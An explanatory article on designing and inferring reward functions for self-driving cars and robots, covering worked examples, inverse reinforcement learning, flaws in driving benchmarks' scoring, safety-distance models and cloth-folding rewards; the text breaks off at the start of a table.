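# Writing and learning reward functions for self-driving cars and robots

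## Rewards, policies and demonstrations

A reward function assigns a number to each step of a machine's behaviour. Engineers use reward functions to specify what a self-driving car or robot should do, and a computer searches for the behaviour with the largest total. People can write the function themselves, deciding what to count and how much weight to give it. Satisfactory functions have proved hard to write for driving and for physical robots, and since about 2000 researchers have also tried to infer them from recordings of people doing the task. Both approaches take most of their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

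### A car behind a lorry

A car is driving on a road with two lanes in its direction. A lorry 40 metres ahead in the same lane is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The outer lane is empty, and the car could travel at 25 metres per second.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here it is the lane, position and speed of both vehicles. How much to include depends on the purpose. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in a city, while the designer of a racing car also has to model the engine, tyres and suspension. An *action* is what the car does in one step. In this example a step lasts four seconds, and the car can hold its speed, speed up, brake or change lane. A *transition* is the change from one state to the next.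 It is usually uncertain (the lorry driver may brake), so engineers describe it with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule the machine uses to choose an action in each state. Part of a policy might be "If the lorry is less than 50 metres ahead and the outer lane is free, pull out".

To write a reward for this road, a designer first picks *features*, measurable properties of the situation. Three will do here:

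- progress: the distance covered in the step, in hundreds of metres;
- short gap: 1 if the car and the lorry share a lane with less than 30 metres between them at any moment in the step, otherwise 0;
- lane change: 1 if the car changes lane in the step, otherwise 0.

The reward for a step is then a weighted sum:

reward = 2 × progress − 1 × short gap − 1 × lane change

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) defined a driving reward as a weighted sum of features, such as whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The weights determine how much of one feature is worth giving up for another.

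Now compare two drives of five steps. In the first, the car stays 40 metres behind the lorry and covers 60 metres a step. In the second it pulls out at once, covers 100 metres a step, and cuts back in at the start of the third step with only 20 metres between its rear bumper and the lorry. (The sums treat changes of speed as instant, and take the lorry as 15 metres long and the car as 5.)

| Step | Reward for staying behind | Overtaking car | Reward for overtaking |
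|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | pulls out | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | passes the lorry | 2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | cuts in 20 m ahead | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | drives on | 2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | drives on | 2 |
| Return | 6 | | 7 |

The *return* is the total reward over a whole run. Overtaking the lorry has a return of 7, and staying behind it has a return of 6. If the designer changes the weight on lane changes from −1 to −2, with the road and vehicles unchanged, the return for overtaking drops to 5 and staying behind becomes the better drive. The two returns are equal at a weight of −1.5.

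Because transitions are uncertain, a policy has to be scored on its average return. Another driver might sometimes block the outer lane just after the car has pulled out. The car then spends the second step braking, covers only 20 metres, and moves back behind the lorry. Under the original weights, that drive returns 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 4. If this happens on one attempt in three, overtaking returns an average of (7 + 7 + 4) / 3 = 6, the same as staying put.

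The specification also includes a *discount factor*, written γ and between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. The first step's reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. In tasks with no fixed end, a γ below 1 keeps the total finite. The choice of γ also affects which behaviour scores best. Overtaking earns less than staying behind the lorry at first, because of the lane change, and more afterwards. It therefore still wins when γ is 0.9 (5.57 against 4.91) but narrowly loses when γ is 0.3 (1.67 against 1.71). At γ = 0 only the first step counts, so the car stays behind the lorry, which earns 1.2, instead of pulling out, which earns 1.

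### Costs for planners, rewards for learners

Many vehicles and robots plan their movements instead of learning by trial and error. A motion planner uses a model of how the vehicle and its surroundings move to compare possible paths, then takes the one with the lowest *cost*. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain that a cost in motion planning or control theory is a return in reinforcement learning multiplied by minus one, and they treat designing one as equivalent to designing the other.

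A planner's engineer might charge the car 2 for every hundred metres by which it falls short of full speed, 1 for a short gap and 1 for a lane change. Staying behind the lorry then costs 4 and overtaking costs 3. Each figure is 10 minus the return in the table, so the ranking is the same. (This works because both drives last five steps. Where runs differ in length, adding a constant to every step can change which run is best.)

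Planning and reinforcement learning find the best behaviour in different ways. When the model is complete, a planner can use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task and stores the lowest-cost way to finish from each state. In a small network of routes that Gammelli and colleagues work through, the best route within three moves costs 19, while the best within five costs 18. With *n* variables in the state and *M* possible values for each, the method has to evaluate *M* to the power *n* states at every stage, so five variables with 50 values each already give more than 300 million. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the exhaustive calculation or a known model. It improves the policy from experience, often in a simulator. Neither method repairs a bad specification because, as Knox and colleagues put it, a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

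### Three uses of demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person, the demonstrator, doing the task. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the word only for recordings that include both the states and the actions taken in them. Footage from a roadside camera would not qualify, because it shows where a car went but not how its driver used the pedals and steering wheel.

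The most direct way to use demonstrations is to copy the actions, which researchers call *behaviour cloning*. An engineer collects pairs of states and actions from a demonstrator, picks a form for the policy (usually a neural network), and adjusts it to match the demonstrator's actions as closely as possible. Given enough recordings of drivers coming up behind slow lorries, the network will output "pull out" when the lorry is 40 metres ahead and the outer lane is empty. Nobody has to choose reward weights, and the car does not have to experiment in traffic. However, the policy does not include the drivers' reasons for pulling out, and its small errors can compound as they take the car into situations missing from the recordings.

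*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same recordings to infer a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is good. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe cloning as dealing with how an expert acts and inverse reinforcement learning as dealing with why. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the lorry example, suppose the weights on progress and on short gaps are known to be 2 and −1. Assuming the driver chose the higher return, a lane change must cost them less than 1.5 if they overtook and more than 1.5 if they stayed in lane. A single overtaking manoeuvre is consistent with any cost below 1.5, and Ng and Russell already saw it as a key issue that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Practical algorithms fit all the weights at once to many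 demonstrations, typically by alternating between adjusting the reward and finding the best policy for it.

Demonstrations can also keep a reward-trained policy close to human behaviour. The need is clearest in self-play, where a policy trains in simulation and the other road users are copies of it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, since copies of itself can adapt to that. *SPACeR* (2025) lists milder problems, such as unnatural acceleration and overly sharp swerves. Both works first train a reference policy on human driving, then penalise the new policy for departing from it while training on the reward.

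The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the sum over all actions of *p* × log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the reference policy's probability of taking the action and *q* is the new policy's. If the reference pulls out behind lorries 70% of the time and the new policy does so 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. If the new policy does so only 10% of the time, it is about 1.03. The engineer sets a multiplier that determines how much extra reward would justify such a departure. Cornelisse and colleagues compute the penalty in the situations that the new policy itself reaches, so the human data still influences the policy outside the recorded scenes.

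Their reward is +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They tested the policies on 10,000 unseen traffic scenes in which the other road users replayed recorded human movements. The policy trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Adding a reference policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for a model trained by imitation on 52 days of driving. But the 30-minute policy left the road more often than the one without human data (1.4% against 0.6%). With only ten minutes of data, the share of scenes with any contact, whoever was to blame, rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. The replayed road users also cannot brake or make room in response to the policy, so the test measures how well a policy fits in with recorded driving rather than with live drivers.

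### Testing a policy on its own driving

In an open-loop test, the evaluator replays a recording and checks at each moment how closely the policy's output matches what the human did. In a *closed-loop test*, the machine's actions determine what it encounters next. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comfortably Stuck* that real driving is closed-loop, because every scene a driver encounters follows from the driver's earlier actions, including mistakes.

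The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives two structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. First, open-loop scoring penalises valid alternatives. If the human in the recording overtook a lorry, a policy that stays behind it loses marks, even though staying behind is safe. Second, open-loop scoring tests the policy in situations the expert reached instead of those the policy would reach itself. A policy that drifts slightly towards the verge at every step loses few marks, because the replay keeps returning the car to the human's position.

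Most closed-loop testing takes place in simulators for safety, but the simulator's software can distort the results. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined Bench2Drive, a widely used set of simulated routes, and found that its default controller often replaced a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, the driving score of one well-known model, UniAD, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of another, VAD, barely changed. The benchmark's comfort score was also flawed because it counted comfortable seconds, including every second the car stood still. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary, so using it in a reward would encourage the car to stop. Counting comfort per metre driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

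### The classical reason for inferring the reward

Cloning needs no reward function. The usual reason for inferring one anyway is that, in Abbeel and Ng's words, the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They presented this as the presupposition underlying reinforcement learning and did not try to prove it.

In the lorry example, the reward consists of three features and three weights, while a policy written as a table has 2,000 entries, covering 50 gaps, 10 speeds, two lanes and an outer lane that is either free or occupied. If the lorry speeds up to 24 metres per second, a policy cloned from drivers stuck behind slow lorries may still pull out, because all of those drivers did. With the lorry at this speed, maximising the original reward favours staying behind, which returns 9.6 over five steps, compared with at most 9 for pulling out.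 Gammelli and colleagues make the same case with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, whereas an inferred reward might capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets the expert never used.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, goes further and argues that an engineer with the right reward function does not need to know the details of the human's policy. But a demonstration may not be enough to identify the right reward function. The driver who overtook the slow lorry showed only that a lane change costs less than 1.5. Behind the faster lorry, pulling out is better if a lane change costs less than 0.4 and staying is better if it costs more, and the demonstration is consistent with both. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is also narrower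 than their phrase suggests. Their algorithm yields a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward, but it may not recover that reward. Whether inferred rewards transfer better than copied actions therefore still needs to be tested.

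## Why a reward for driving is hard to write by hand

Abbeel and Ng turned to demonstrations in their 2004 paper because, although both could drive competently, they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for "driving well". A driver on a highway balances a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, keeps clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. In practice, they wrote, engineers tweak the weights by hand until the machine behaves as they want. Based on conversations with engineers in industry and their own work on several robots, they believed that the difficulty of writing reward functions by hand was a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning.

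According to a footnote, a driver may be maximising "personal happiness". That reward is easy to state in English but hard to write as a function of the state, which is the form a computer needs.

Knox and colleagues later broke the difficulty into parts. Together with Abbeel and Ng's remarks, their analysis gives an argument with six premises:

1. Good driving has many attributes, from arriving on time to not frightening the passenger.
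2. A computer has to calculate each attribute from sensor data.
3. The designer has to trade the attributes off against each other with exact numbers.
4. The right trade-offs differ between people and between places.
5. No accepted test shows that a reward function is right.
6. An optimiser exploits whatever is wrong with it.

### What "nobody can write it" might mean

A reward function for good driving exists if a good driving policy does. Given a policy that drives well and picks one action in each state, the reward can be 1 whenever the car takes that action and 0 whenever it takes another. A car that maximises the total reward will then copy the policy exactly. This is useless in practice, because whoever writes the reward already has to know what a good driver does in every state. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also assumes that a true reward exists, made up of known features with unknown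 weights.

A more modest conclusion is that a suitable reward exists, and may even be short, but engineers have not yet learned to write it. Evidence for this has to come from the rewards they have written so far.

An engineer might also write a good reward and have no way to show that it is good. Being better at writing rewards would not solve this problem, and neither would inferring the reward from demonstrations. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one. They add that methods for learning rewards have traditionally relied on features that people pick in advance, so choosing attributes is still difficult. Neural networks can learn rewards without hand-picked features, but an engineer then has less to inspect.

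### Progress, the law and the passenger

Knox and colleagues list the attributes of a drive as progress, journey time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and the effects on everything outside the car, including the climate. They tried to define three of these and had difficulty with each.

Even a reward for progress, which looks easiest to write, can give the same score to two taxis that passengers would value very differently. If the reward for each step is the distance covered towards the destination divided by the length of the route, a completed trip adds up to 1. A taxi that always stops exactly halfway then averages 0.5, and so does a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer a cancellation to a walk from the halfway point. Rewarding only arrival does not solve the problem,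 because some drop-off points are nearly as good as the destination and others are worse than staying at home. How much worse depends on the passenger's plans. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more than someone going there for a snack, and the car is unlikely to have that information.

To score how well a car obeys the law, a designer could add up the penalties for each offence. These include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes time in prison, which have no obvious common unit. They also leave out the harm an offence does to others. If the designer adds that harm, a crash may count twice, once as lawbreaking and once as a collision. Somebody also has to encode the traffic laws and penalties of every region.

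The passenger's experience is even harder to define. A driver who brakes later than the passenger would like can frighten them even if the situation is safe throughout. A collision term does not measure this fear. Surveys after each ride might, but self-reports are biased and the surveys would annoy people. Repeat bookings may be a better measure, though they come long after the braking and also depend on the price.

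Even a well-defined attribute can be hard to measure. To judge whether a car ran a red light, a computer needs to know the light's colour. nuPlan is a benchmark that tests driving software on recorded city traffic, and its makers inferred the colours from the way other vehicles moved. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that this method was right for 68.7% of visible lights in about 1,000 hand-labelled frames. An off-the-shelf image-recognition system that had not been trained on nuPlan's pictures was right for 66.4%. A red-light penalty based on either method would have used the wrong colour about a third of the time.

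### The cost of running a red light

After designers find a way to measure an attribute, they still have to decide how much weight to give it, and driving benchmarks show how widely their choices can differ. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) ran one policy on several benchmarks and called the benchmarks' definitions of good driving "sometimes contradictory", giving red lights as an example.

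CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard, scores a drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each red light the car ran multiplied the score by 0.70, and each collision with another vehicle multiplied it by 0.60. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaced these factors with 1 / (1 + the sum of the penalties), where running a red light adds 0.40 to the sum and colliding with a vehicle adds 0.70. The two versions give almost the same score for a single offence.

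In nuPlan, a car that causes a collision with another vehicle scores zero for that scene, but the score has no term for red lights. Because it does have terms for progress and comfort, running a red light can score better than braking hard for it. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), version 1 of NAVSIM, another benchmark based on recorded driving, also had no traffic-light term, but version 2 gives zero to any drive that crosses a red light.

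| Benchmark | Effect of one red light | Effect of one collision with a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.0 | score × 0.70 | score × 0.60 |
| CARLA 2.1 | score × 0.71 | score × 0.59 |
| nuPlan | none | score 0, if at fault |
| NAVSIM 1 | none | score 0, if at fault |
| NAVSIM 2 | score 0 | score 0, if at fault |

An otherwise perfect drive through one red light therefore earns full marks, about 70% or nothing, depending on how it is scored. The difference may be partly practical, since nuPlan's labels for this offence were often wrong, which made it hard to penalise. nuPlan's makers called their scoring an "initial proposal", hand-tuned for their own data, and acknowledged that it rewards conservative driving. Researchers still use it, and *Driving is a Game* (2025) ranks planners by the same kind of formula.

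On a real road, the weights also have to suit the people they affect. Knox and colleagues name passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents, among others, and note that values and driving culture differ between regions. A manufacturer could write a separate reward function for each region, or one very large function that takes the region as part of the state. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made the weights an input to the policy during training, so an engineer can change them later without retraining, though someone still has to choose them before the car sets off.

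A weighted sum may also be the wrong way to combine the terms. If a trip succeeds only when the car arrives and hits nothing, no weighted sum of those two conditions will equal 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

### Nineteen published rewards

Much of the evidence that researchers write driving rewards badly comes from Knox and colleagues. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including all they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten papers, they tried to reconstruct the whole reward function, mostly by writing to the papers' authors. They then applied eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault. Failing any of the last three is a warning.

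| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for helpful-looking behaviour, with no guarantee that it is harmless | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Reward ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 rank crashing halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 |
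| Learnable loopholes | Trained car misbehaves in a way that the reward encourages | No blatant cases; one racing car clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | No term for an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome, such as crashes and repair bills | No count given |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until training worked | All 8 teams that described their process |
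| Incomplete description | Paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the step length or the conditions that end a run | 9 of 10 |

The shaped rewards gave cars points for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping their distance or steering straight. Each is a rule of thumb that fails in some situations. A penalty on lane changes, like the one in the lorry example, discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian room. Researchers have proved some forms of shaping harmless, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely had such a guarantee. Only two of the eight papers acknowledged the shaping.

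A hand-written reward can rank a car that crashes above one that stays parked. The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 added 1 for each metre of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway would score about 500, and a parked car would score 0. Jianyu Chen and colleagues' 2019 reward subtracted 10 for a collision but added 4.9 for every tenth of a second of driving at 5 metres per second. The collision penalty was therefore equal to the reward for about a fifth of a second of driving, although a crash also ended the run.

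All eight teams that described their methods had trained a car, looked at what it did and revised the reward until they were satisfied. Abbeel and Ng had described engineers working in much the same way. Knox and colleagues object that this fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, with unknown effects if either changes. They make an exception for designers who learn from a car's behaviour what they really wanted and revise the reward only to reflect that.

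The survey shows that researchers published rewards with elementary faults at leading venues, usually without comment. It does not show that a team trying to write a reward for public roads would fail, because the papers described research projects, and one of the nine rewards in the crash comparisons came from a racing game, to which road-safety standards do not apply. Low crash penalties also served a purpose, since an untrained agent crashes constantly and soon learns not to move if each crash carries a very large penalty.

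### How large a crash penalty has to be

The risk-tolerance check converts a reward into a crash rate. Suppose that on a 10 km route a parked car has a return of 0, a successful trip 100 and a crash halfway −300. If a share *p* of trips succeed, the average return is 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0.75. That means three successful trips for every crash, or 3 × 10 + 5 = 35 km of driving. Under this reward, sending the car out beats leaving it parked as long as it crashes less than once every 35 km. Knox and colleagues give the general formula:

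km per crash at break-even = (*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × route length

The same calculation can start from a target crash rate and find the penalty needed to reach it. If the target is, for illustration, one crash per 800,000 km, the car has to complete about 80,000 trips for every crash. The crash penalty then has to cancel out 80,000 rewards of 100, so it must be about 8 million. A penalty of 300 is too small by a factor of more than 26,000, even though it is three times the reward for a trip.

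Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans of different ages drive between crashes that the police record, and made a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, the most dangerous group in the comparison. None of the nine rewards had a break-even rate as safe as that group's crash rate. The strictest, from a project called LeTS-Drive, subtracted 25,500 for a collision at 5 metres per second. Even so, it gave driving a higher score than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers, partly because it also subtracted 0.1 for every tenth of a second spent waiting.

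A car trained with the −300 reward still scores best by never crashing, so the break-even rate does not predict how it will drive. The small penalty matters when a riskier manoeuvre would gain points in some other way. An extra crash risk of one in a thousand lowers the expected score by 0.4 points, a thousandth of the gap between 100 and −300, so any manoeuvre that gains half a point justifies the risk. With a penalty of 8 million, the same risk lowers the expected score by about 8,000 points.

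With a penalty that large, a policy at the start of training again learns to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value.

### The missing test

Sanity checks can expose a bad reward, but a reward that passes them all may still be wrong. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward matches the interests of the people it affects, and no written account of current practice. Official statistics don't help much either. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the software gives up control or a safety driver takes over. The figure doesn't account for how difficult the roads were, and a nervous safety driver can worsen it by taking over often, even while preventing collisions.

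Serious accidents are too rare for an engineer to judge a reward quickly by the driving it produces. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the human rate in the United States at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. A car that was exactly as dangerous would have about a 37% chance of completing a million hours, or 30 million miles, without one. Demonstrating a thousandfold improvement on human drivers would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to restart the count whenever they changed the planning software. They argued that simulation would not solve this problem, because a new policy might confuse real drivers with strange behavior that does not confuse simulated ones.

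Optimisation tends to find faults that designers miss. In one well-documented case, CARLA's 2.0 leaderboard, people did the optimising. Every offence multiplied the score by a number below 1, so on a long route a car could lose more points through offences than it gained by driving further. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, calculated how far a car should drive to maximise its expected score. If an average kilometre of driving multiplies the score by *I*, a car that completes a share *x* of an *L*-kilometre route can expect a score of about 100 × *x* × *I*^(*xL*). That score is highest after −1/ln(*I*) kilometres, if the route is longer than that. Their own model had an *I* of 0.43, so it should have stopped after 1.18 km on routes averaging more than 10 km.

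Zimmerlin and colleagues made their driving system stop after 1.5 km. On the public validation routes, its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while the share of the route it completed fell from 69% to 11%. They reported this flaw in the scoring formula themselves and proposed a new formula. None of the good entries on the leaderboard had completed more than 18.1% of its routes, and the researchers inferred that all of them were stopping early, whether or not their makers had planned it.

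*Leaderboard 2.1* has a different penalty formula, which *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes as a strong incentive to finish the route. A car that commits offences at a constant rate now always gains by driving further. The old score was the product of two easily understood quantities, and its designers knew the field well.

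### Pricing everything in money

Measuring every outcome in a common unit might supply the exact trade-offs a reward needs. Knox and colleagues propose a reward in dollars, equal to the change in expected profit summed over everyone the drive affects. They value non-financial outcomes at what people would pay to gain or avoid them. Some of these prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation used a "value of a statistical life" of $11.6 million in 2020, which is equivalent to people paying $116 each to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying.

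Pricing every outcome in dollars makes trade-offs consistent, but the public may not accept the result. If a 10 km taxi ride brings everyone concerned a total benefit of $20, and the only cost of a crash is about $11.6 million per death, driving breaks even at one death per 580,000 rides, or 5.8 million km. On Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' figures, human drivers cover about 48 million km per fatal accident, so the dollar reward would favour running a fleet even if it were about eight times as deadly as human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect society to insist on machines a thousand times safer than people. A designer who raises the price of a death until the fleet becomes acceptable is back to tuning a weight by hand.

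Using money as the objective also doesn't help with attributes that lack a definition, such as the passenger's experience. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this for a self-driving car.

### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) avoids most weights by ranking rules by priority. Each rule in a *rulebook* is a function that measures how badly a drive breaks it. A speed-limit rule, for example, might count the seconds spent above 45 km/h. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company that used the method on its cars.

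When a parked vehicle blocks part of the lane, a car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the line and leave more room. If the designer's rulebook ranks getting past highest, stopping is the worst choice. The car then crosses the line if clearance ranks second and lane-keeping third, and squeezes past if those two are reversed. The designer can also leave clearance and lane-keeping unranked relative to each other, in which case either way of passing satisfies the rulebook. Censi and colleagues gave their planner each order in turn, and it produced the matching path.

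In a harsher test, the planner received false data showing that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead and were moving slowly towards the car, one of them on the wrong side of the road. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. With all collisions ranked equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

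nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. They regarded every ranking below human safety as open to discussion, and wanted informed public debate, not engineers, to settle the rankings that concern safety and liability.

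Ranking the rules removes only some of the numbers that people have to choose by hand. Someone still has to decide whether a speeding rule measures the time spent over the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. Rules of equal rank can also be combined in a weighted sum, and in another of the nuTonomy experiments, changing the weight changed the car's path.

A parked car is less likely to hit anyone than a moving one, so if nothing lower in the ranking can make up for a higher chance of collision, the car should stay parked. To get it moving, the designer has to pick a level of risk to treat as zero, which is as hard as setting the crash penalty.

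*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used rulebooks in a vehicle controller. The nuPlan and NAVSIM scores have a simpler, two-level structure. A serious offence sets a drive's score to zero, and a weighted sum ranks the remaining drives.

### Formal safety distances

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye took collisions out of the trade-off. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the legal duty of care mathematically. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists its five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any collision that you can avoid without causing another. A car that follows these rules should never cause an accident. It may still be in one, because a car surrounded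 by traffic cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it.

The rule against hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap, which a designer can calculate from the worst case. In that case, the lorry ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only as hard as it is certain to manage. The gap must be at least the difference between their stopping distances.

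Suppose both vehicles are moving at 15 m/s. The car takes 1 second to respond, gains up to 2 m/s in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lorry can brake at 8 m/s². The car covers 16 metres before braking and 36 while braking, and the lorry stops in 14, so the minimum safe gap is 38 metres. On these figures, the car that stayed 40 metres behind the lorry was safe, but the reward in that example was too lenient because it penalised only gaps below 30 metres.

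*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars obeying the lengthwise part of RSS do not collide. RSS is still widely used. *ScenePilot* (2026) adapts it to generate dangerous scenes for testing. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) classes a situation as dangerous when both the lengthwise and sideways gaps are too small.

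The proof holds only if the numbers in the formula are right, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left those to discussion with regulators. If a wet road cuts the car's reliable braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the minimum gap rises from 38 metres to 50, and following at 40 metres is no longer safe. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that no single set of values suits all conditions. Values cautious enough for ice would slow traffic on a dry day.

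*SafeCast* (2025) estimates the limits on braking and acceleration from the recorded movements of surrounding traffic, so the values again come from human behaviour. *VLM-CASE* cites calibration studies in which values matched to average drivers could be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

RSS also depends on what the car can see. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* points out that a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead cannot be sure of keeping its distance. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that RSS can also assign responsibility in a questionable way when a driver helps other road users by departing from the prescribed response.

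The five rules don't cover most of driving. A car can follow all of them without ever leaving its parking space. A planner still has to choose among the safe manoeuvres, deciding how fast to go and whether to overtake. For that choice, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a function that estimates the long-term value of each manoeuvre. The function is learned by reinforcement learning, which requires a reward.

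## Why robot rewards are hard to write, and what optimisers do with them

A car already measures some of what a driving reward needs, such as its speed and the distance it has covered. A laundry-folding robot has no sensor that measures whether a shirt is folded, so its designers need a way to score neatness from camera images before they can weigh it against speed.

### Measuring a folded shirt

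A fold is easier to score in simulation, where the software knows the position of every part of the cloth. *Learning Efficient Robotic Garment Manipulation with Standardization* (2025) treats a garment as a grid of particles and accepts a fold if the particles lie, on average, close enough to their positions in a target fold. Those positions aren't available for a real shirt, so for the real robot the researchers compared outlines, which don't show a sleeve bunched up underneath. They divided the area where the robot's fold and a person's fold overlapped by the total area the two covered, and accepted any result above 0.8.

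People also fold shirts in more than one way, so comparison with a single target rejects some good folds. *ClothDojo* (2026) scores folds without a template by combining five measurements: how far the garment's area has shrunk, how flat it is, how rectangular its top surface is, how much the material overlaps, and how close it lies to the table. On garments not used for tuning, the score separated good folds from bad with a balanced accuracy of 85.4%, meaning that the error rates for good and bad folds averaged about one in seven.

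In *ALOE* (2026), the robot loses a point for every step until the clothes are "neatly folded", and gets a separate penalty for failures such as grasping several layers at once, shaking the clothes repeatedly or folding before flattening. The designers could list these failures in advance, but they described success only in words, so someone or something still has to judge whether the clothes are neat. *RoboFolDeX* (2026) grades finished garments from 0 to 5 for neatness, because robots with similar success rates can leave the clothes in very different states.

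### Outcomes missing from the reward

A reward function gives zero weight to any outcome it leaves out. Suppose a robot earns one point for carrying a box across a room and loses 0.01 points for every second it takes. If a vase stands on the shortest path and walking round it takes two seconds longer, the robot scores 0.02 points more by knocking it over. Knox and colleagues, quoting Dario Amodei and colleagues, write that omitting an attribute "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but would also have to account for the glasses, cables, pets and wet paint in a home. Amodei and colleagues proposed penalising the robot's overall impact on its surroundings, though Knox and colleagues warn that this may share the problems of reward shaping.

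A reward function can leave out an outcome as serious as an injury. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines a simulated care task in which a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the task's standard reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

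### Success that comes late or never

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The simplest reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy moves more or less at random and almost never stacks the bricks, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The researchers added rewards for earlier stages until the arm learned the whole task.

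| What earned a reward | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
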